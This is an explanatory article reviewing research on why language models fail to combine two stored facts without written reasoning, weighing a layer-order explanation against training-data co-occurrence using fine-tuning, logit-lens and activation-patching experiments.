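# Why language models struggle to combine two stored facts: layer order or training-data co-occurrence?

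## Two-hop questions and what happens when a model answers at once

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In the process it picks up many facts that it can recall on request, such as a singer's spouse or a politician's birthplace. It is less reliable at combining them. A model may answer two simple questions correctly but get a third wrong, even though the third requires only the answers to the first two. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in the order of the network's layers or in the documents the model learned from.

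In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented a person called Russ, whose spouse, Hay, was born in a city called Showing. (The names look odd because the authors wanted words that the model reads as a single unit.) "What is the birth city of Russ's spouse?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts in sequence. The first hop leads from Russ to Hay, and the second from Hay to Showing. In the notation of this literature, Russ is entity e1, Hay is entity e2, and Showing, the answer, is e3.

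Hay is the bridge entity, which means Hay is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. The question never mentions Hay. A model can write down the intermediate step ("Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay's birth city is Showing"), which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can reply "Showing" without writing any steps, which is a latent answer.

The difficulty arises when a model answers without writing out its intermediate steps. In 2023, Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap, which they defined as the share of two-hop questions a model fails even though it can answer both of the underlying single questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the gap as persistent and reports that the failures vary considerably between domains and settings. The gap has some practical importance because, as Balesni and colleagues point out,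 a system that has to write down its intermediate steps is easier to oversee than one that can work through them silently.

### One pass through the layers

Both explanations depend on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes a question. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). A stack of layers then refines each vector, one layer after another. The changing vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *PatchLens* as the model's running state for that token.

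A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention lets a position read only the states at its own and earlier positions. In the question about Russ, the last position can therefore use whatever the model has already computed at "Russ" and at "spouse". The MLP works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) says that MLPs hold the vast majority of a transformer's parameters and seem to store most of the facts. An MLP can be treated as a lookup table that receives a state standing for "Russ's spouse" and adds something that stands for "Hay". Real networks are messier, and a single lookup may take several neighbouring layers.

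The layers run once, in a fixed order. The network computes h(i, l), the state at position i after layer l, only from the states h(j, l−1) at positions j up to and including i. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but not down the stack. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if an earlier position computes something only at a high layer, an attention head in a lower layer has no access to it and may have to compute it afresh. If a model with 32 layers arrives at "Hay" in layer 20, only layers 21 to 32 can use that result during the same run, and this holds at every position in the text.

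After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the final state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. Each run of the network produces one token. To get a second, the software appends the first to the input and runs the whole network again.

This is why it helps to write the bridge entity down. With a chain of thought, the model first has only to produce the token "Hay". In the next run "Hay" is part of the input, and its vector passes through every layer from the first, so the fact about Hay's birthplace can sit in a low layer or a high one. Balesni and colleagues emphasise a second benefit, which is that the written token presents Hay in a form the model knows from training, where it learned Hay's birthplace from sentences with "Hay" as an input token. In a latent answer, the network has only its internal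 result from the first lookup, which may not be a usable input for the second. Writing the bridge entity down would address either obstacle, so the success of chain of thought does not show which one was responsible.

### Three ways to measure what the network does

The experiments on this question use two tools for looking inside a network. One is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step, normally run only at the top, to a state from a middle layer to produce a ranking of tokens. If "Hay" ranks high at layer 15 while the model processes the question about Russ, the first hop has probably succeeded by then. This reading is approximate. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

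Activation patching changes a model's internal states instead of only reading them. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains, the researcher overwrites some states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input, and observes what happens to the output. For example, a researcher could save a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", replacing that one state was enough to change the answer.

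Chance-level loss is a measure of performance, and a more sensitive one than accuracy. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it:

L = −ln p(e3 | question)

A model that is confident and right has a loss near zero. A model that has learned only that the answer is one of 200 cities, and gives each the same probability, has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. Shuffling the answers so that each question is paired with the wrong city doesn't change this loss, so the loss on shuffled answers serves as the chance level. A model with a weak preference for the right city would have a loss below that level, but its accuracy could still be zero because accuracy counts only the top guess.

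### The failure with invented facts

Questions about real people and places make a poor test of latent composition. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have often appeared together in a model's training text, so the model can answer correctly without working out the year. It may also guess a frequent answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

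Balesni and colleagues instead made the facts up. In their first experiment, they took models that had already been pretrained on a very large body of text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of new material. This material consisted of 693 triplets such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Hay is Russ's spouse and Showing is the city where Hay was born. For each triplet they prepared four question-answer pairs: one for each single fact, one for the two-hop question with a chain of thought, and one for the two-hop question with a latent answer. They wrote each pair in 30 different wordings, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model learn the fact and not just the sentence.

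They then divided the triplets into two groups.

| | Single facts | Two-hop question, chain of thought | Two-hop question, latent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 triplets | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 triplets | Training | Test | Test |

This comes to 68,580 training pairs. The group of 450 was included to encourage the models to learn the general procedure of looking up the spouse and then the spouse's birth city. Without it, one could object that the fine-tuning never required a latent two-hop answer. For the group of 243, the training data contained only the single facts, each in its own document. A model that answered two-hop questions about these triplets could not have memorised the answers or learned an association between the two names, since no training text linked Russ to Showing.

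The experiment used four models: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each test question came after 20 solved examples from the training set, so the format is very unlikely to have been the problem. For latent answers, the instructions told the model to reply directly and add no other text. For the open-weights models, Llama and Qwen, the experiment also allowed only tokens that belonged to a valid test answer and included a check that a correct reply did not also contain the bridge entity.

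All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out a chain of thought. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse with a chain of thought than GPT-4o-mini. The paper suggests the cause may be OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which other researchers had found to produce weaker generalisation in the larger model. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed at chance in every model, and for Llama 3 8B it averaged zero over three training runs.

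The loss results are consistent with this. In Llama and Qwen, the models for which it could be computed, the loss on the correct latent answers was nearly identical to the loss on shuffled answers throughout training, so the models did not have even a slight average preference for the right city.

The score on single facts is, by itself, weak evidence that the models knew those facts, because the test questions were the same ones used in training and rote recall would have been enough. The chain-of-thought results are better evidence, because there a model had to retrieve both facts to answer a question it had never seen, and it usually did. So the facts were in the network and available for use, provided that the model could write "Hay" before it needed Hay's birthplace.

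Balesni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B twice, first without the chain-of-thought examples and then without any two-hop examples. Chain-of-thought performance got worse in both cases, but latent performance was at chance in all three versions. Training on hundreds of latent two-hop examples about other people had no measurable effect on the model's ability to answer the question about Russ at once.

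The design has two possible weaknesses. Each bridge entity in the 450 triplets appears in exactly two single facts and one two-hop fact. Earlier experiments on small transformers suggest that the ratio of two-hop to single facts affects whether a network learns to compose facts or just memorises the answers, and the authors concede that their ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to compose. Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pretraining. A real city appears in many contexts in a model's pretraining text, whereas Hay appears only as someone's spouse and as someone with a birthplace.

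The 2024 version of the paper nevertheless conjectured that current language models cannot compose separately learned facts without a chain of thought. It called this the "two-hop curse", after the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer the question that runs from B to A. The authors later added a notice to that version saying that newer evidence supported a more nuanced reading. The revised paper withdrew the general claim because models answered above chance without a chain of thought when the two facts had shared a training document or when one of them came from pretraining. The result of the first experiment still stands for the conditions it tested, in which a model learns two invented facts through fine-tuning on separate documents.

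Those four models date from 2024, and newer ones do considerably better on questions about the real world. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly. This figure is somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. The evaluation suppressed it by starting the model's reply for it, and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back, but there is a small chance that some reasoning took place unseen. Even so, it is no longer plausible that language models are generally unable to combine two facts without written reasoning. The question is why latent composition works for some pairs of facts and fails completely for others that the model can recall just as well.

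The first experiment alone does not settle this question. For the 243 test triplets, the two facts never appeared in the same document, and neither fact was ever used in a two-hop example. The experiment also doesn't show at what depth the network stored them. Any of these factors could have caused the zero result.

According to the layer-order explanation, the model fails to combine the two facts because the second is not stored in a later layer than the one where it resolves the first. The model runs through its layers only once, so it may not identify Hay until after it has passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace.

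According to the data explanation, a model can combine two facts only if they appeared together in a training document (document co-occurrence). Another version requires only that each fact was used in some two-hop training example, not necessarily with the other (compositional exposure). Under either version, a model could store both facts at suitable depths and still fail on the question about Russ because its training had not taught it to combine them.

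## The layer-order explanation, premise by premise

The layer-order explanation rests on the design of the network, and it is short enough to write out in full:

1. To give a latent answer, a transformer runs its layers once, in a fixed order.
2. It retrieves any given fact in a narrow band of neighbouring layers.
3. The second lookup needs the result of the first. The network cannot retrieve Hay's birthplace until it has arrived at Hay.
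4. Therefore the second fact must lie in a higher band than the first.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the revised version of the paper on Russ and Hay, gives an example in which the first fact is in the 20th layer and the second is in the 10th. This order breaks the requirement in step 4.

Even if the second lookup comes late enough, it might fail for some other reason, so a model won't necessarily combine two facts that meet the requirement. Much of the disagreement over the experiments depends on this point.

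Premise 1 describes how a standard transformer works, and nobody disputes it. In Llama 3, attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so anything the MLP adds in layer 12 is available to both attention and the MLP in layer 13. If a lookup took only one layer, the second fact could be stored just one layer after the first.

Premise 3 does not hold for a network that has learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, because such a network can answer the question without arriving at Hay. The design of the first experiment excluded this case.

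Premise 2 is the weakest. Balesni and colleagues take it from earlier work that traced each fact to a few neighbouring layers, but facts learned through fine-tuning may not be so localized. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two pathways for retrieving fine-tuned facts. The model can add the information while it processes the tokens of the entity's name, or recall it at the last token before the answer, partly in the feed-forward blocks of the final layers. Either pathway was enough for some facts, but the model needed both for others. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, also found that fine-tuning can store facts in both early and late layers. If a model can retrieve a fact at two depths, that fact may be above another at one depth and below it at the other.

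### Three versions of the explanation

A model can break the requirement in three ways, which lead to different expectations about how often it will fail.

In the wrong-order version, the model stores facts at many different depths, and some pairs fail because the fact needed second is in an earlier layer than the fact needed first. For example, the model could combine a spouse fact in layer 8 with a birthplace fact in layer 15 to find where someone's spouse was born, but not if the two depths were swapped.

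In the same-band version, the network stores all facts of this kind at roughly the same depth, for example in layers 10 to 14. The result of the first lookup is ready only at the end of these layers, and later layers store no such facts, so the second lookup fails for nearly every pair.

In the late-resolution version, the problem arises during a particular run. The network may store Hay's birthplace well above the layers where it usually retrieves a spouse, but on this question it identifies Hay later than usual. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposes this for pretrained models, in which the first hop may finish at layers that no longer contain what the second hop needs. The paper reports that copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. On this account, failures should depend on how late the model identifies the bridge entity.

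*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides direct evidence for such a deadline. Shi used questions that describe the bridge entity without naming it, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the state in one layer with the state the model produces when it reads the entity's name in the sentence "This is about …". This supplies the result of the first hop at a chosen depth.

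| | No replacement | Best layers for the replacement | Highest accuracy with it | Entity named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2–10 | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 0–10 | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 6–12 | 20% | 22% |

Accuracy is low even when the question names the entity because Shi kept questions whose second fact the model didn't know. Depth still had a clear effect, as accuracy fell back towards the level without the replacement when the replacement came above the best layers. The effect was sharper in a separate test of Qwen3-4B with an invented relation, where accuracy rose from 10% to 80% when the bridge entity arrived in layers 8 to 16, but reached at most 17% when it arrived in layer 24 or later.

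In Llama-3-8B, then, a bridge entity that appears only halfway through the layers may come too late. Shi also found that later positions kept using the bridge entity well beyond that point. When Shi blocked attention to it from layer 16 upwards, the model kept 84% of its correct answers, and when the block began at layer 18, it kept 95%. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, attention to the bridge entity mattered until about layer 24. This fits poorly with premise 2, because the network seems to need the bridge entity early and to use it over many more layers than a lookup in a narrow band would take.

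### Where the 50% prediction comes from

Balesni and colleagues use the wrong-order version to make a numerical prediction. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two facts needed to answer a question would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only obstacle, latent accuracy would then be around 50%.

To derive this, call the depth of the first fact d1 and the depth of the second d2, and suppose that each is equally likely to take any value, independently of the other. By symmetry,

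P(d2 > d1) = 1/2

For a three-hop question only one of the six possible orders would work, so the same reasoning predicts about 17%.

Accuracy in the first experiment was at chance level, far below 50%, which would have meant about 120 correct answers on the 243 test triplets. The average loss was also almost equal to the chance-level loss. It would have been about half that if a model had given nearly all of the probability to the right city for half of the questions and guessed on the others.

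This refutes the prediction, but the prediction depends on assumptions beyond the four premises: each fact has a single copy, the depths are independent and evenly spread, a lookup takes very little depth, and the model succeeds on every pair in the right order.

Balesni and colleagues call 50% a lower bound because a network may store some facts more than once, which gives the second fact more chances to lie above the first. The depth of a lookup works in the opposite direction. Suppose that facts lie within a region of M layers, that a lookup takes w neighbouring layers, and that the second lookup can begin only after the first has finished. A lookup can then start in N = M − w + 1 places, and if all of them are equally likely, the share of usable pairs is

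P = (N − w)(N − w + 1) / 2N²

This holds if the region is at least twice as deep as one lookup. In a shallower region, two lookups do not fit one above the other, so no pair is usable.

| Layers that one lookup takes | Usable pairs if facts lie anywhere in 32 layers | Usable pairs if facts lie in a 12-layer region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 46% |
| 4 | 39% | 19% |
| 6 | 32% | 2% |
| 8 | 24% | 0% |

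The predictions in the left-hand column stay far above the observed result, so the first experiment counts against facts being spread evenly over the whole network. In the right-hand column, the prediction falls quickly once facts share a region not much deeper than a lookup. At the bottom of that column, the explanation becomes the same-band version, which predicts a score of zero.

The fine-tuned facts may well have been stored at similar depths, because the models learned all of them at the same time, from short questions and answers written to the same templates. The 243 test pairs are also not independent trials, because they all combine the same two relations, a spouse and then a birth city. If a fact's depth depends mainly on its relation, every spouse fact might lie in a later layer than every birthplace fact. The wrong-order version would then also predict an accuracy of zero, or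 of 100% if the order of the relations were reversed.

Models do score near 50% on real-world facts, but this is probably a coincidence. Shi's three main models answered 51% to 54% of two-hop questions about facts learned in pretraining. That falls to 30% to 37% under stricter scoring, which rejects replies that name the bridge entity and requires the answer in the first clause. Questions about real people and countries may also allow shortcuts, so neither range measures the share of facts that are in the right order.

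### Training each fact into its own layers

The 50% argument cannot rule out the same-band version, so the better test is to deliberately store the facts in the right layer order. Balesni and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained it on the same invented facts as before, but in stages, updating only some of the layers in each stage and freezing the weights of the rest.

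| Stage | Training material | Layers that training could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-hop facts (Russ's spouse is Hay) | 0–12 |
| 2 | Second-hop facts (Hay was born in Showing) | 12–24 |
| 3 | Two-hop questions, with and without a chain of thought | All |

Stage 3 gave the model a chance to learn to connect the two halves. It used the same split between training and test triplets as the first experiment.

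Training in stages can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it learned earlier when it trains on new material. Stage 2 could damage the spouse facts, and stage 3 could damage both kinds of fact. The three stages were run twice to limit this damage.

They compared the experimental model with two controls. One was the baseline from the first experiment, which learned everything in a single stage with all layers trainable. The other went through the same stages as the experimental model, but all its layers stayed trainable throughout. Without this second control, they could not have ruled out staging alone as the cause of a failure in the experimental model.

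The staging also worsened recall of single facts and two-hop performance with a chain of thought, though both stayed above zero. The experimental model therefore had not retained all of the facts it was supposed to combine. If a model retained 70% of the spouse facts and 70% of the birthplace facts, for example, it would have both facts for only about half of the test questions. That would lower its best possible score, but not to chance if the model could combine the facts it had.

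The model still failed the latent questions. Restricting each kind of fact to its own layers reduced the test loss slightly, but the loss stayed close to chance level, and Balesni and colleagues concluded that the intervention had not produced two-hop reasoning. The slight reduction could mean that the model had begun to favour the right cities very weakly. It could also mean that the model had become less confident in its mistakes, since a model that confidently names wrong cities has a higher loss than one that spreads its guesses evenly.

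### Why the result leaves placement open

The experiment rules out a strong form of the layer-order explanation, that the order of the facts is the only obstacle. If it were, training the spouse facts below the birthplace facts should have produced many correct answers. It did not, so correct placement was not sufficient, at least as this procedure achieved it.

If a model fails to combine two facts stored in the right layer order, that doesn't show the order is unnecessary, because something else may also be preventing the model from combining them. To show that it is unnecessary, an experiment would have to find a model that combines two facts even though the second is stored in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues couldn't test whether reversing the order would make the model fail, because it didn't succeed at any version of this task.

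The procedure also may not have put the facts where it was meant to. Freezing layers controls which weights change, but not the layer at which the answer becomes available to the rest of the network. Training layers 0 to 12 could leave a faint signal in the residual stream that only the upper layers, with their existing weights, turn into "Hay". The first hop, finding the spouse, would then resolve late even though the trained weights were in the right order. A logit lens reading at layer 12 during the two-hop test questions could have checked for this, but the paper reports no such measurement for the layer-selective model.

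A second intervention in the same paper targeted the depth of the first hop more directly. It added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the last token of its description. In one variant, the hidden state there had to predict the bridge entity's token through the logit lens. In the other, it had to resemble that token's input embedding. The models learned to do this on the training questions, where the extra loss reached zero, but not for new people. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss was around 10, which is close to chance, and latent accuracy did not improve.

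The paper correctly counts this as a failed attempt to help the model with the first hop. The attempt can't show what happens when the first hop succeeds early, because the first hop never succeeded at layer 10 on the test questions. So neither intervention produced a model that had verifiably reached "Hay" by the middle layers and before the layers that store birthplace facts.

Even if the facts were stored in the right order, the second hop may not have been able to use the result of the first, as Balesni and colleagues suspect. In stage 2, the upper layers learned Hay's birthplace only from questions that contained the written name. A fact learned this way can be stored at the right depth and still be unavailable without the written name.

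### Other experiments that control depth

A better test of whether placement matters would start from a case where composition works. Models can sometimes combine a newly learned fact with one from pretraining. Feng and colleagues used this ability to test the effect of depth in OLMo-7b, an open language model. They built two sets of invented facts.

In the first set, the new fact supplied the first hop. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the test asked what people in John Doe's city speak. In the second set, the new fact supplied the second hop. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The score for each question was the right answer's rank among the possible answers, ordered by the probability the model gave them. This measure can detect partial success that accuracy would miss.

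When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use new facts as first hops but not as second hops. When they fine-tuned only the late layers, the pattern reversed. The layer-order explanation predicts this result. If the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it has to retrieve that fact early enough for later layers to use what it already knows about Tokyo. If it learns who the mayor of Tokyo is, it has to retrieve that fact in a layer after the one where it identifies the city.

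The result shows that placement can matter for facts that a model can combine, which the experiment on Russ and Hay could not show. It does not explain why models fail to combine two invented facts. In each question behind this result, one of the two facts came from pretraining, and the network may store such facts in a more flexible form.

Shi reports a similar asymmetry with AlphaEdit, a method that edits a model's stored facts about a subject by changing weights in its early MLP layers. The questions came from MQuAKE, a dataset of altered real-world facts and questions about their consequences. The table gives the share of two-hop questions the edited models answered correctly.

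| Altered fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second hop only | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Both hops | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Facts in the early layers worked fairly often as first hops but hardly ever as second hops. In the bottom row, both facts lie in the same early layers and almost every question fails, which resembles the same-band version. But those questions would probably have failed anyway, because an altered second hop rarely worked even by itself.

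This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rows differ both in depth and in whether the question names the altered fact's subject. AlphaEdit ties the new fact to the subject named in the prompt. The question names the subject of the first-hop fact, but the subject of the second-hop fact is the bridge entity, which the question never mentions. Shi attributes the failure to this difference. The numbers would be the same whether an early lookup runs before the bridge entity is available or responds only to a written name.

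Ordinary fine-tuning, which could change every layer, did much better on questions that ended in an altered fact, answering 81% to 89% correctly. Some of that success may have come from overtraining. Shi trained each edit for 40 epochs, and afterwards the models correctly answered only 26% to 42% of questions about other subjects with the same relation, all of which they had answered correctly before. A model that repeats the new answer too often will sometimes be right without working out the second hop.

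*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* controls depth most completely, though in a very small network. It trains an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. 95% of the facts were in-distribution (I) and could also appear in two-hop training examples. The other 5% were held out (O), so the model saw them only as single facts. Two letters name each test set, one for each hop in order, so IO questions combine an in-distribution first hop with a held-out second hop. After ordinary training, the model failed on the IO and OO questions.

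To find where each lookup took place, the authors blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the relation's position from reading the entity. This did a great deal of harm in the lower layers but little in layers 6 to 8, so the network must normally finish retrieving a single fact before layer 6. For two-hop questions, they stopped the last position from reading the position that held the bridge entity. This made almost no difference in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

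This is close to a small-scale case of the same-band version. Training on single facts stored them in the lower layers, where the first hop takes place, but the second hop needed them in the upper layers. The in-distribution facts did not have this problem because two-hop examples had also trained the upper layers to use them. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) likewise reports that transformers did not learn a fact as a second hop unless it had appeared in that position in a two-hop question.

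The researchers then taught the held-out facts to the upper layers directly. They collected the internal states that represented each entity and relation at layer 5 during two-hop questions, fed the matching pair for each held-out fact into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answer. Between rounds they repeated some ordinary training to preserve the model's existing abilities. The model never saw a two-hop example that used a held-out fact, but its accuracy on the IO and OO questions rose substantially after 7,750 training steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training.

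A variation shows how delicate such an intervention can be. After each epoch, the researchers trained the upper four layers on all the single facts, feeding them the vectors that normally enter the bottom of the network. Accuracy on IO questions rose to nearly 100%, but it reached only about 4% on OO questions and fell to about 6% on OI questions, compared with more than 80% on OI questions under standard training. The failures had moved from questions with a held-out second hop to questions with a held-out first hop. The researchers suspected that learning the same facts in two forms had caused interference. When they trained the two halves of the network separately and removed the single facts from the ordinary training, IO accuracy stayed high, while OI accuracy rose to 25% and OO accuracy to 15%.

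These results come from an eight-layer network in which every entity is a single symbol, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model such as Llama 3 8B. But the results suggest why the layer-selective experiment may have failed. Balesni and colleagues trained the upper layers on birthplace facts in which entities were given as written names. In the eight-layer network, teaching facts to the upper layers worked better when each entity was presented in the form that the first hop produces. That method changed both the depth of the facts and the form of their input, so its success cannot show how much each contributed.

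## In what order pretrained models resolve the two hops

The layer-order explanation assumes that the network finds the bridge entity first and the answer only in higher layers. In the experiments on Russ and Hay, the models never answered the latent questions correctly, so there were no successful runs in which to check this. Pretrained models often answer questions about real people and places correctly, so researchers can look inside those runs to see which entity appears first.

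### Where each entity becomes readable

For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each is an unfinished sentence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer. They also tested two shortened versions of each question, which in this example leave out either the song's title or the words that ask for its performer. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model, since it evidently didn't need both facts.

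The experiments used six models with 32 to 80 layers and two samples of questions per model. One sample had 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly. The other had 202 to 595 questions that it got wrong although it could recall each fact on its own.

The study read the model's internal states with a method from *Patchscopes* (2024). The researcher saves a state while the model processes the question, then inserts it into a second prompt. That prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, ending in the letter "x", which the saved state replaces. The model then continues the text. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved state probably represented him. This method can detect an entity in early layers where the logit lens would rank its name too low to notice.

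Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the last token of its description ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the question ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable and, in brackets, the share of questions where it became readable at all.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question failed | Answer, question answered correctly | Answer, question failed |
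|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) | 17.5 (47%) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | 16.9 (71%) | 16.9 (33%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) | 17.2 (40%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | 30.7 (86%) | 35.9 (50%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (65%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | 13.5 (77%) | 17.2 (52%) |

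In all six models, the bridge entity appeared an average of 4 to 9 layers before the answer when the model answered correctly. The layer-order explanation assumes this sequence.

The difference between successes and failures is less clear. The bridge entity appears later in failures for only four of the six models, and at least two layers later in only two of them, although the paper concludes that it generally appears later when a model fails. Llama 3 8B fits that conclusion best, with an average of layer 8.9 for successes and 11.9 for failures.

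Biran and colleagues also looked for the layer at which information about the bridge entity moves to the end of the question, partly by blocking attention in seven layers at a time. In five of the six models, the transfer happened earlier in failures than in successes. For Llama 3 8B, it happened at layer 7.5 on average in failures, well before the bridge entity became readable, which suggests that information may reach the last position too soon. But for a correctly answered question, a block counted only if it made the answer wrong, while for a failed question, any change in the model's text counted. That difference alone could make the transfer look earlier in failures.

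### Copying a later state into an earlier layer

If the model resolves the bridge entity too late for the layers that could use it, moving it to a lower layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran the model on a question, saved the state at one position after some layer, and ran the same question again with the saved state inserted at a lower layer. For example, a state moved from layer 15 to layer 5 passes through the layers in between a second time.

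Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position patched. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 39% when applied at the end of the description and 47% when applied at the end of the question.

These repairs support the "too late" explanation because the patch adds no outside information. It takes a state the network computed itself and changes which layers process it next, leaving the weights the same. If the answer then appears, the network had the necessary knowledge but failed to combine it in an ordinary single pass. One explanation is that lower layers store the second fact, and those layers had already run by the time the network identified the bridge entity.

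The percentages should be read with caution because a failure counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has about 500 combinations. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, about 39% of failures would look repaired. The real attempts are far from independent, and the successes followed a pattern. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the end of the question worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all the repairs, but the percentages are an upper limit on what any fixed choice of layers could achieve. The paper acknowledges that back-patching is a tool for analysis and not yet a practical way to answer questions.

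A patch also changes the form of the input. A low layer normally receives a state that has had little processing. After the patch, it receives one that may represent John Lennon more clearly, or in a way closer to what the network produces when it reads his name. The repair could come from this better input as well as from the extra layers. Shi's replacement experiment separates these two explanations somewhat better. The inserted state came from the same layer as the state it replaced, so its form suited that layer, but accuracy still fell when it was inserted at too high a layer.

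A repair also doesn't identify which step had failed. In sentences like the one about "Imagine", almost the whole question comes before the end of the description, so the state at either patched position can draw on both relations. As the table shows, the right answer was already readable at the last position in 33% to 65% of failures. In some of these cases, the second lookup may have worked, and the patch may only have strengthened a right answer that had been weaker than a wrong one.

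*Patchscopes* includes a small two-hop test on Vicuna 13B, with 46 questions for which the model represented both facts correctly. Patching worked best when the state representing the bridge entity was inserted into layers 6 to 16. The paper suggests that by the later layers, the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. If so, the model must resolve the bridge entity before the last position collects its information, and it could do so too late even if the second fact is stored in a high layer.

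Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, in *Back Attention*, turned the same idea into a component that a network can learn to use. After the normal pass, a lower layer attends to states that higher layers have already computed. A one-layer transformer with this component learned faster than an ordinary one. A two-layer transformer also learned faster than the ordinary one-layer model, but the one-layer model with back attention had only 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model. Like back-patching, the component gives lower layers both another chance and a different input, so its success does not show whether timing or form is the problem.

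### What changes with model size

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured the two hops separately, using 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts and the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To complete one of the prompts, a model must name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

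For the first hop, they defined a recall score R, the log probability that the logit lens assigns to the first token of the bridge entity's name at the end of its description. They then replaced "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". If the model performs the first hop, R should be higher for the original song.

For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall makes the model treat the two-hop question more like the direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. If p1 and p2 are the model's output distributions for the direct question and the two-hop question, and H is the cross-entropy between them, their consistency score is

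C = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

A higher C means that the two outputs are more alike. The researchers moved the state h at the end of the description slightly in the direction that raises R fastest:

h(α) = h + α ∇R(h)

They counted the second hop as present if C began to rise as α increased from zero. Chance is 50% for both measures. The table gives the highest share of prompts that passed at any one layer.

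| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop (different song) | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop (different relation) | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

On average, evidence for the first hop was stronger in larger models, but evidence for the second was not. Results varied widely between kinds of question. For questions about the president of the country with a certain anthem, the second-hop figure was above 80% in all three models.

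A deeper network has more room for a second lookup if each lookup takes as few layers as it does in a shallower one, but the table in *Hopping Too Late* suggests that lookups take more layers in deeper networks. The bridge entity, which is the result of the first hop, first became readable about 34% of the way up the network in Llama 3 70B, compared with 28% in Llama 3 8B.

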